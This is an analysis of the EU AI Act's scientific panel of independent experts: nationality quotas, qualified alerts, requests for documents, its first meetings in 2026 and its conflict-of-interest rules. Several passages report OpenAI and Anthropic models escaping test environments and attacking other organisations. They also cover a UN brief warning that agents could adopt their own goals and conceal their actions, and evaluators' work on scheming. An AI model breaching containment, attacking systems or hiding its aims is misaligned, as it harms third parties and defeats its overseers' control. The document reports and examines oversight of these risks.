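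Zenner drew a different lesson from the drafting. He credited much of the code's adoption to the vice-chairs, who brought practical knowledge and "put in countless hours", and he wanted the Commission to appoint people in their twenties and thirties who do similar work to the panel. Only two of the eight vice-chairs, Anderljung and Castets-Renard, are on the panel. It isn't known how many of the others applied.

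### Did the quotas cost expertise?

Zenner's main objection was that states the size of Malta or Cyprus might not each be able to supply an expert prepared for the most advanced AI. He recalled earlier European expert groups full of generalists who were "far away from advanced tech developments". He urged the Commission to use the exceptions in the regulation to choose specialists, above all people who had tested models independently of the companies that make them.

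The published list allows a rough estimate of how much the minimum mattered. Where a country has two or three members, the Commission appointed more than it had to, so the minimum did not determine those appointments. Fourteen member states, Iceland and Norway have one member each, so at most 16 of the 60 seats can have gone to someone the Commission would otherwise have passed over. The true number is probably lower, because one of the 16 is Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the members wanted as chair.

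The maximum of three may have restricted the selection as much as the minimum did. Seven countries reached it, including Germany and France, and a fourth specialist from any of them had little chance of a seat. The four-fifths rule was slightly less restrictive in practice, since it would have allowed twelve members from outside the EEA and the Commission appointed eleven.

The quotas are based on nationality, not place of work, so the Commission could also recruit Europeans from universities abroad. This eased the shortage that worried Zenner, but it weakens one argument for the quotas, because an expert who left a small country years ago may know little about its authorities or companies.

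The quotas still helped to win the governments' approval for the regulation, and they make it harder for a government to dismiss the panel's advice as the opinion of a few American and British universities. They may also help national authorities, which can ask the panel for assistance when they are short of technical staff. A member who speaks the language and knows the local administration may be easier for them to work with.

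Any specialised skill the panel loses because of the quotas should matter little for most of its tasks. The Commission can assign each task to a rapporteur and two contributors, so three good specialists may be enough. A qualified alert, however, needs a majority of all 60 members. Specialists who find a danger in a model therefore need the support of at least 31 members, some of whom will have no background in that kind of risk.

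## What the panel can do: qualified alerts and requests for information

The strongest formal power of the scientific panel's 60 members is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a particular model, which the AI Office must assess. They can also test models on the European Commission's behalf, help national authorities, and ask the Commission to obtain documents from a provider. They cannot fine a company or take a model off the market. *Article 68*, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lists more routine work, such as helping to develop benchmarks and advising on which models carry systemic risk.

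The same article forbids members to take instructions from anyone while they perform these tasks. But the Commission controls many of the arrangements for each task, including who works on it and who gets paid. The implementing regulation of March 2025, which also set the nationality quotas, sets out the details.

### Grounds for an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a GPAI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk ..." or meets the conditions in Article 51. A model that meets those conditions counts as a model with systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties.

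Suspicion is a low standard, so members don't have to prove that a model is dangerous. But under the first ground, the risk has to be concrete. Test results suggesting that a particular model can break into hospital networks without help would probably be enough, but a general fear that AI models are becoming too good at hacking would not.

The second ground helps the AI Office find models it does not know about. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the level of systemic risk, or when they learn that it will. A provider might fail to notify, or might match the capabilities of models above the Act's computation threshold while staying below it. The Act's *Recital 113*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, presents alerts as an addition to the AI Office's own monitoring.

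Neither ground clearly covers unreleased models. The Act's definition of a GPAI model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* quotes, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A panel member who learned that an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment could still tell the AI Office, but the legal basis for a formal alert would be uncertain.

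Article 90 has applied only since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 90*). The panel would therefore have had no formal procedure for issuing alerts during the first year of the GPAI rules, even if the Commission had appointed it in time.

### The vote and the two-week period

An alert must give a contact at the provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. Members can add anything else they consider relevant, including information they gathered themselves. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, they can start preparing an alert at any time without anyone's permission.

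An alert needs the votes of 31 of the 60 members, however many take part. Being absent therefore has the same effect as voting against, and an alert with 30 votes in favour and none against would fail. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. It is unclear whether silence could count towards the 31 votes.

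The panel sends the alert through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide, and can later correct or withdraw it there. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert, starting when it is complete. At any time before deciding, the office can require more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives.

The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office may ask follow-up questions. Two weeks is very little time for the office's small evaluation unit to assess a warning about a complex model, so these questions may become routine even if nobody wants to delay an alert.

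The AI Office must either launch one of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. It must inform the AI Board before launching a measure. If it closes the alert, the regulation does not require it to tell the Board or to give the panel its reasons. Article 90 says the European Commission "may" use its powers, so the process is less automatic than Recital 163 suggests when it describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

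### What can follow an alert

The mildest measure is a request for information. The Commission can ask for the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, or for anything else it needs to check compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must also mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

The Commission can go further and evaluate the model after consulting the Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* lists a qualified alert as a particular reason to do so when investigating systemic risks. This option exists only for models that already count as carrying systemic risk. If the alert concerns another model, the Commission must first classify it or show that the provider's documents were not enough to check compliance.

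The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a provider may offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

This sequence could be too slow in an emergency. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. To take interim measures, the Commission needs an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act, so a convincing alert about a dangerous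 model would not be enough if the provider had met all its duties.

An alert can also change a model's legal status. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model below the computation threshold still counts as having systemic risk if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) lists criteria that include parameter count, training dataset size and number of registered users. The provider must then meet the extra duties in Article 55, and the Commission adds the model to a public list. The provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons for the request.

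The European Commission's *Article 52* mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk, but not after an alert that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which is the more obvious case. The omission is probably a drafting error and should matter little, because the Commission can designate models on its own initiative. Designation is also not among the measures in Articles 91 to 93, so the AI Office could formally close an alert without rejecting it, and the Commission could still designate the model.

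### Asking for a company's documents

Panel members will often lack evidence because the companies hold the most revealing test results. The panel cannot demand these results itself and has to ask the Commission to demand them.

Only a rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a task, can make a request for information, and at least a third of the panel (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office weighs the request against the protection of trade secrets within two weeks of receiving it in complete form. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to send the request to the provider. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the Board on the requests it received and what it decided.

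Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the provider's answers, and only for a limited time. They must first describe how they will protect the information, and the AI Office can still withhold it if it foresees a security problem.

This restriction could make an alert harder to pass. If the best evidence is confidential, only three members will have seen it, and the other 57 will have to vote based on what those three are allowed to tell them. Some will trust a respected colleague, but others, especially those from a different field, may choose not to vote, which has the same effect as voting against the alert.

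Members who start an alert themselves need no permission, but they cannot request company documents until the Commission appoints a rapporteur, which it "may" do after consulting the chair. Without a rapporteur, they have to rely on published research, news of incidents and their own tests. If at least three members want a hearing with outside stakeholders, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. The participants and conclusions must be made public, so hearings are poorly suited to obtaining trade secrets.

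Informal cooperation can make the procedure unnecessary. In autumn 2026, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's own requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the regulation requires no vote for that.

### Evaluations and help for national authorities

The Commission can directly appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it has to recruit other independent experts through an open call or a procurement procedure. This makes the panel a convenient source of evaluators for the AI Office, which has few technical staff.

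Evaluators can examine a model far more closely than a rapporteur who reads documents. The 2026 regulation allows the Commission to demand every level of access that the provider's employees have, including access to the model's weights and source code. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, since the provider could otherwise learn which weaknesses they were looking for and fix only those.

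A provider may object to an evaluator it considers unqualified or not independent. A panel member who serves as an evaluator may have to give up other panel work, because the Commission must reassign any task in which the evaluation could affect the member's impartiality.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market, can also ask for the panel's help. Under the European Commission's regulation, they send the request to the AI Office, which considers whether the help is necessary, how busy the panel is and whether other member states would still have access to experts. The office has two weeks to decide and must explain a refusal. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

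This help mainly concerns products built on AI. The Commission has exclusive competence over GPAI models themselves, according to the text of the Digital Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 69 of the AI Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to ensure that member states have timely access to the experts, so it could not easily reserve the panel for its own use.

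### An invented case

Suppose a company sells a GPAI model in the EU that took slightly less than 10^25 operations to train, so nobody has classified it as carrying systemic risk. The company, dates and votes below are invented, but the steps follow the Act and the two implementing regulations.

| Date | What happens | How it could stop here |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Three panel members read research suggesting that the model can break into hospital networks on its own, and begin to prepare an alert | They have no time for unpaid work |
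| 25 January | The Commission consults the chair and appoints one of the three as rapporteur and the others as contributors | The Commission appoints nobody, so the three have only public evidence |
| 1 February | 24 members authorise a request for the company's test results | Fewer than 20 members agree |
| 15 February | The rapporteur answers a question from the AI Office, which makes the request complete | The rapporteur cannot show that the results are necessary |
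| 26 February | The Commission tells the company to supply the results by 19 March | The AI Office refuses and gives its reasons |
| 24 March | The three members gain access to the results | The AI Office fears a leak, or the results dispel the suspicion |
| 12 April | The panel adopts the alert with 33 votes in favour, 15 against and 12 members not voting | Only 30 members vote in favour |
| 27 April | The panel answers the AI Office's questions about the alert, and the two weeks begin | The panel withdraws the alert |
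| 10 May | The AI Office informs the Board, and the Commission requests more documents from the company | The AI Office closes the alert without giving reasons |
| 14 June | The Commission designates the model as carrying systemic risk | The Commission finds that the model does not meet the criteria |
| 5 July | The AI Office has consulted the Board and starts an evaluation, in which a panel member takes part | The AI Office decides that the documents are reassuring enough |
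| 15 October | The evaluation has confirmed the danger, and the Commission makes the company's promise of stronger safeguards binding | The evaluation finds no serious concern |

If three of the 33 supporters had missed the April vote, the alert would have failed, even with 30 votes in favour and 15 against.

The whole case takes nine months, and the model stays on sale throughout unless the Commission orders interim measures. The three members could have saved about two months by relying on the published research. But they might then have found it harder to convince 31 members, or the AI Office might have asked them for the test results they had decided not to request.

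### How far the panel depends on the Commission

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, run the panel's secretariat. The panel can adopt its rules of procedure only if the secretariat proposes them and agrees to them. The Commission also chooses who works on each task, but must consult the chair.

The way members are paid reinforces this dependence. The regulation leaves the rate of pay to the Commission's general rules. Members earn a fee for a report that the AI Office has requested but nothing for an alert it did not ask for, even if each takes three weeks. This rewards the work that the Commission already wants, though members with a secure university post may not mind working unpaid.

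Some of these limits have good reasons behind them. An alert concerns a named company, whose customers and investors could react before anyone had established the facts. The regulation cites the possible implications for the provider as a reason for requiring a majority. The provider has no right to a hearing before the panel votes, whereas the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before imposing a fine. It therefore makes sense for the Commission, whose decisions a company can challenge in court, to make the final decision rather than 60 part-time experts acting on a suspicion.

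Trade secrets are a good reason to limit who can read company documents. Most panel members are academics, and some may later work with a competitor of a company whose test results they have read. Three readers are also less likely to leak something than sixty.

These arguments don't explain why the AI Office can close an alert without giving reasons. The office must give the panel reasons even when it refuses a request for documents, and must do the same for a national authority when it denies help. A confidential explanation to the panel and the Board would protect the company just as well as silence does. An explanation would be most useful if the Commission had a political motive for doing nothing, such as avoiding another dispute with the US government, because the experts could judge whether the office had answered their evidence.

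The pay rule is easier to defend, since members could otherwise invent tasks for themselves at public expense. The Commission could address that concern by paying only for alerts that win a majority.

The public might never hear of an alert that the AI Office had closed. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the regulation doesn't specify whether an alert counts as either. The secretariat is also exempt from publishing anything that would reveal trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". Members must keep any such information they acquire through the panel confidential, which could make it risky for them to protest in public. Under the 2026 regulation, even a company that faces a fine cannot see the panel's internal documents. This protects experts who argue frankly about a powerful firm, but it also prevents the company from checking how the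 panel reached its view.

### Rules of procedure and alerts so far

The panel does not seem to have issued an alert by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions none and reports that on 23 November members were still discussing the scope of their initial work. The panel could still have issued an alert, since the AI Office has no clear duty to announce one.

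The panel also appears to have no published rules of procedure, although the regulation requires the Commission to put them online. The Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, has the members' biographies and declarations of interests but no rules, and the account of the November meeting does not mention their adoption. The Advisory Forum, whose members took office on the same day as the panel's, adopted its rules on 16 November, as Uuk reports.

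Members could probably issue an alert without such rules, because the majority requirement is in the regulation. They would have to improvise the rest, including how long colleagues have to vote and how to present evidence that most of them may not see.

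## The panel's first work, June to November 2026

The scientific panel met at least three times in its first six months. It does not seem to have published an opinion or recommendation in that time. Its only known contribution to enforcement is a set of questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations during the summer.

### Three meetings

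| Meeting | Format | Subjects | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First regular meeting, date unknown | Online | Unknown | Unknown |
| Special meeting, 9 October | Online | Loss-of-control incidents, monitorability, recursive self-improvement | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Second regular meeting, 23 November | In Brussels and online | The AI Office's enforcement work and the panel's first topics | Further work planned in five areas |

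The European Commission calls the panel's meeting on 23 November its second regular meeting, which is the only evidence of the first. The first must have taken place online, because the panel did not meet in person until November. Members may have used it to nominate their chair and vice-chair, whose names were on the Commission's website by 5 November.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, took part in the special meeting on 9 October. Its first subject was loss of control, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Members also discussed monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes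 out before it acts. Another subject was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which could speed up development beyond what regulators can keep up with. The Commission lists these subjects on its page about the panel without stating who proposed them.

On the morning of 23 November, the AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and the priorities for which it needed their scientific input. Members could also suggest topics "for discussion with the AI Office". In the afternoon, members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control.

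Apart from evaluations, these areas closely match the four risks that the code requires signatories to assess in every case. The main addition is "socio-technical risks", which usually means risks that depend on how people and institutions use a technology. The panel could consider discrimination under this heading, which the code's chairs removed from their list.

By then, the panel had used almost a quarter of its two-year term and was still deciding exactly what to work on. That was slow for a body meant to warn about a fast-moving technology, though 60 part-time experts who had never worked together as a group were bound to need some months to organise.

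The panel's leaders had also begun to contact the other advisory bodies. Uuk reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës met the Advisory Forum on 16 November and spoke there with the AI Board's chair, Jean Carberry, about how the three bodies could work together. The Board discussed the same question with the leaders of the panel and the Forum two days later.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

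Both incidents happened while the companies were testing their own models. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations.

The Commission first relied on documents that the companies had disclosed voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on the AI incident site Bot Mutiny that relays a Euronews report. The office then sent formal requests for information. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on the afternoon of 9 October, the day of the panel's special meeting. A few days later, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the requests concerned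 "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

This timing makes it hard to tell what the panel contributed. The European Commission says the panel has supplied questions since the special meeting, but the first requests seem to have gone out by that afternoon. Most likely, the Commission sent a second round of requests. According to Uuk's summary, the news outlet Rapporteur reported in November that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information. The questions in that report closely match the ones the Commission lists when it mentions the panel's help, so the panel probably contributed mainly to these.

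The companies had to list all instances in which models had breached containment, including the two known incidents and any they had not disclosed. The Commission also asked whether the EU had been affected, which matters for its authority to act, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and in their safety and security practices. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code's safety and security chapter, so the AI Office can compare their answers with what they promised there.

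Another question was about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This is the best sign of the panel's influence, because monitorability was on the agenda of the special meeting and Virkkunen had not mentioned it in Dublin. The "monitoring" in her statement was about how people use the models. But the AI Office could also have chosen the subject for both the meeting and the requests. The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel.

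Members helped the AI Office with its own requests instead of using the slower formal route, which needs the approval of a third of the panel. But this left the AI Office to decide which of the experts' questions to send.

### The replies and a possible investigation

Both companies have replied, but neither they nor the Commission seem to have published the answers. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. In its account of the November meeting, the Commission does not mention whether panel members will see the replies. The members' expertise might be more useful for assessing the replies than it was for the questions, since a company can easily write that it has improved its safeguards, but an outsider needs technical knowledge to judge whether the improvement would have prevented the incident.

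Bloomberg also reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, the report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission has not confirmed it.

Any investigation would face a legal difficulty because the AI Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already disputed in October whether the Act reaches that far. Euronews' headline, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), presented the case as the first test of the rules.

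The answer may depend on which models were involved and whether they were already on the EU market. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the Act did not apply. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined in September to say which model versions were available in the EU. The panel can help establish what the models did and what the companies should have foreseen, but lawyers and eventually the courts will have to decide what the exemption covers.

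### How many people the AI Office has

In June 2026, Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July, Stan gave another figure for the office's safety staff, saying that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people.

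If both figures describe the same unit, they differ by at least five people. Some staff may have left, the lower figure may exclude managers and administrators, or the 36 may be only those who carry out evaluations. Virkkunen's figure has the better source, because she gave it in a formal reply to a member of parliament, but she had a reason to present the office as well staffed. On either count, between a quarter and a third of the AI Office works on the safety of the most advanced models.

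Virkkunen added that most people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This expertise suits the summer's incidents, but the unit must also judge risks from biological weapons and large-scale manipulation, which require different knowledge. The panel has 60 members, more than the whole unit by either count of its staff. They work part-time, but they can cover specialities for which the office could hardly justify a permanent post.

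The AI Office also looks for expertise beyond the panel. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. In these evaluations, outside assessors usually work inside the company that develops the model. An earlier workshop led to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on the qualifications and independence such evaluators need. The code lets companies skip an external evaluation if they cannot find a qualified evaluator, so the office needs to know what counts as qualified before it can challenge a company's claim that it could not find one.

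For cybersecurity, the office can also turn to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Müller had asked his question after revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model, and Anthropic had offered ENISA access to it. Virkkunen pointed out that from August the AI Office could require companies to give such access if necessary. This strengthened the office's legal position but added to its work, since someone has to examine the models.

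### Criticism of the pace

The Commission received its enforcement powers on 2 August, and the first publicly known requests to OpenAI and Anthropic came almost ten weeks later. By early October, critics in Europe were faulting both the speed of enforcement and the resources behind it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) collected some of this criticism, including an attack by an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, which is harder to dismiss as routine opposition. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a campaign group with an interest in strict enforcement.

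The Commission has answered that enforcement is already under way. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers the mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents new, and writes that the Commission had taken up its new powers step by step over the previous six weeks. At a conference covered in the October newsletter, Virkkunen promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations.

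These statements address the complaint about pace better than the one about resources. The threat of a recall is not very credible if the AI Office lacks the staff to show that a model is dangerous. Cooperation with national organisations might help, but some member states have reported a shortage of technical experts.

The Commission could probably have asked some of its questions several weeks earlier, because a request for information does not require proof of a breach and both incidents were public knowledge by the time of Regnier's statement in September. It was still right to read the documents the companies had volunteered before demanding more, and a hasty case against two large American companies could fail in court.

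The organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among the signatories of an open letter to EU leaders in November. Besides faster action, according to Uuk, they wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The panel has experts in both subjects, but the AI Office would need to give them tasks and access to the evidence.

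### Adviser or source of warnings?

The panel has so far worked mainly as an adviser to the AI Office. Its one known contribution went into the office's own requests, and in November the office presented its priorities to the panel before members suggested theirs. The Commission expects the panel to continue "in close cooperation with the AI Office". But nearly all public information about this work comes from the Commission, which may describe the panel as more cooperative than it is.

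The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded differently to the summer's events, publishing a brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, eighteen days before the EU panel's special meeting. The UN experts found that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. They blamed neglected cybersecurity practices, but were more worried that current training methods could lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, is also a member of the EU panel, so a lack of concern or knowledge among the EU's experts does not explain the difference.

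It more likely comes from the two panels' purposes. The UN panel can address the public, but its brief doesn't oblige companies to reply. Companies can be fined for giving misleading answers to questions that go through the AI Office. The EU panel's quiet method may well be the more effective way to find out what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. But it does little to inform the public, which has not heard the panel's view of either incident.

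The absence of a known alert is weak evidence about the panel's independence. An alert about the two incidents would have given the AI Office no new information, since the companies had already disclosed them and the office was already asking questions. It could also have faced the same dispute over the research exemption. A risk that the AI Office had overlooked or decided not to pursue would be a better test. The panel could start preparing for such a case by choosing some of its own topics. One option is recursive self-improvement, which the panel discussed in October but the Commission did not list as a separate area of work in November.

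## Conflict-of-interest rules and the trade between expertise and independence

Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the scientific panel, is co-founder and chief executive of Apollo Research, which evaluates models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others before release, according to the Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*. He was running the company in autumn 2026, while the panel was contributing questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's account of the panel's work does not name the members who contributed questions, so he may have had no part in them.

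Experts' ties to AI companies are hard to avoid. A university can test a food additive independently, but outsiders can examine an unreleased AI model only if the company gives them access. The people who know the most advanced models best have therefore often worked for the companies, tested models for them or received research funding from them. A regulator that excludes all these people loses knowledge it needs, but if it admits them, it has to decide which ties matter.

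### The general rule for the code's chairs

The AI Office's call required the thirteen chairs to meet only a general test of independence. It did not single out particular kinds of contract or require a gap between working at an AI company and working on the code. Alexander Zacherl, who had worked at DeepMind, could therefore become a vice-chair.

A general rule lets officials judge each case individually, but outsiders can check those judgements only if they see the declarations, which the AI Office had not promised to publish. The chairs arguably had more influence than the panel, but the panel's rules are much more detailed. This is probably because the AI Act itself requires panel members to be independent of providers and to make their declarations public, while it mentions the independent experts behind a code only briefly.

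### The panel's declaration form

For the panel, the European Commission attached a form with eight questions to its call for experts.

| Subject | What an expert must declare | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Jobs, consultancy, legal representation and unpaid posts | Past five years |
| Governance | A part in an organisation's internal decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory body | Past five years |
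| Research support | Grants, fellowships, sponsorship and non-monetary support for the expert or their research institution | Past five years |
| Investments | Holdings of more than €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of its votes | Current |
| Intellectual property | Patents, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Current |
| Public positions | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation, and posts in which the expert represented interests or defended an opinion | Past five years |
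| Family | Interests of a spouse or registered partner, children or parents that could seem to undermine the expert's independence | None given |
| Other | Anything else that could seem to undermine it | None given |

The first three questions cover any organisation with an interest in the panel's field, including non-profits and public bodies, so experts must declare grants from philanthropic foundations as well as money from companies. They must also declare support for their institution. A professor whose institute received a donation from Google has to list it even if none of the money reached the professor's own projects. "Non-monetary support" presumably includes free computing time and free access to models.

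The form has some gaps. Experts don't have to state how much a grant or consultancy was worth, so a reader may be unable to tell a travel grant from the funding of a whole laboratory. The €10,000 threshold applies to each company separately, so an expert with €9,000 in each of five AI companies could answer no to that question. The definition of close family leaves out siblings and unmarried partners without a registered partnership. The last question could reveal such interests, but only if the expert considers them relevant.

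Under the call, the Commission keeps each published declaration online only while the expert is on the panel, and asks search engines not to list it. These limits protect the experts' relatives, whose interests may appear in the declarations, but they also make it harder to check later whether a former member's advice favoured a company that had funded them.

### Exclusion, partial restriction and the vote on alerts

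Declaring an interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials review the declaration and public information, such as the applicant's publications, to decide whether the interest is a conflict. An interest can also count as a conflict if others could reasonably see it as a problem, even if the expert is impartial.

Under the call, officials who find a conflict can reject the candidate or appoint the candidate with restrictions. A restricted member may have to stay away from certain meetings, leave the drafting of an opinion to others, or abstain from discussing and voting on particular items. The call does not mention requiring an expert to sell shares or resign from an advisory board, though a candidate could presumably offer to do so.

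Scientific panel members must update their declarations when their circumstances change. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the panel's secretariat manages conflicts that arise during the term. The Commission also takes conflicts into account when it assigns tasks. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

Conflict-of-interest restrictions have little effect on most of the panel's work, because a task usually needs only a rapporteur and two contributors. They could matter much more in a vote on a qualified alert. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so it would be harder to pass an alert about a company that had worked with many of the panel's experts. If 15 members had to abstain from a vote on an alert about OpenAI because of ties to the company, 31 of the remaining 45 would have to support it.

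Outsiders may not learn of such restrictions, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the declarations but not the officials' assessment of them or any limits the officials have placed on a member. Publishing a short list of restrictions would reveal little that the declarations do not already contain, and would show the public whether the Commission takes the declarations seriously.

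### Two versions of the ban on contracts

Some ties disqualify a candidate, but the two documents that set out the ban differ. The call bars panel members from being employed by an AI provider or having a contractual relationship with one. Article 10 of the implementing regulation contains a similar ban but adds the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The sentence is awkward, but the most natural reading is that a contract that could not affect them in this way is allowed.

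The regulation applies the ban during the term of office, while the call applies it from when the candidate expresses interest. Candidates waited so long that a contract they held when they expressed interest could easily have ended before they were appointed.

| Situation | Call | Implementing regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Job at an AI company during the term | Barred | Barred |
| Paid advice to an AI company during the term | Barred | Almost certainly barred |
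| Contract that ended between application and appointment | Barred | Allowed |
| Research access to a model under an agreement with the company | Barred, if read literally | Depends on the agreement |
| Ordinary subscription to a chatbot | Barred, if read literally | Allowed |
| Job at an AI company that ended before the application | Allowed | Allowed |
| Job at an evaluator that has a contract with an AI company | Not clearly covered | Not clearly covered |

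Research access is the most important case in practice. A company may let an academic test a model more deeply than the public can, on condition that the academic reports security flaws privately or shows the company the results before publication. Private reporting is harmless and may be useful, but advance review could let the company influence what the academic publishes. The regulation allows the Commission to distinguish between these agreements, but the call's wording would exclude researchers with either kind.

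A literal reading of the call would also exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, so the Commission almost certainly did not apply it that way. The regulation is binding, and its wording gives officials the discretion they need. But the Commission could argue that it was free to set a stricter condition, because the regulation leaves the selection criteria to the call.

Potential applicants mostly heard the strict version of the rule. Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* quoted the ban without the qualifying words, although the article was about the regulation itself. *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, a forum post, told potential applicants they could continue their own research as long as it was not for providers of general-purpose models. Some researchers with harmless contracts may have stayed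 away as a result. If the Commission then used the more lenient test, it favoured candidates who had read the regulation closely or applied anyway.

Neither document restricts people who used to work at an AI company. A researcher who left OpenAI a week before applying could join the panel after declaring the job. They would also have to declare any remaining shares worth more than €10,000. Officials could treat the shares as a conflict, but owning them is not automatically banned. When it announced the panel, the European Commission praised the members' experience in "frontier AI" and industry.

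### Members who work for evaluators

Like Hobbhahn, panel member Hjalmar Wijk comes from an organisation that evaluates models. He is chief scientist at METR, a non-profit that has agreements with AI companies. According to *Hjalmar Wijk*, published by METR, he works on identifying which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and should therefore be tested.

The AI Office needs this kind of knowledge. The call asked for experts on deceptive behaviour in models, and Apollo specialises in scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results from Apollo's tests in their safety documents for models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Few academics have probably tested as many advanced models before release.

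An evaluator's contract with an AI company is between two organisations, so the evaluator's employees aren't parties to it and neither version of the ban clearly covers them. This distinction is rather formal, since the evaluator may depend on the company for income, or at least for access to its next model, and a chief executive has more at stake in that relationship than a junior researcher. The declaration form handles such cases better, because experts must list their employer even if they have no personal contract with an AI company.

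Apollo also builds Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents as they write code. The ban covers providers of AI systems as well as general-purpose models. If Watcher is an AI system and is on the EU market, Apollo could count as a provider, and Hobbhahn would then be working for one. The Commission may have settled this question before appointing him.

The European Commission's page on the panel mentions no restrictions on either member, and there is no public sign that either has favoured a company. A conflict is more likely to arise with particular tasks. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered external evaluation, and the companies' answers might describe work that Apollo or METR had done for them. A member from either organisation would then be judging their own employer's work.

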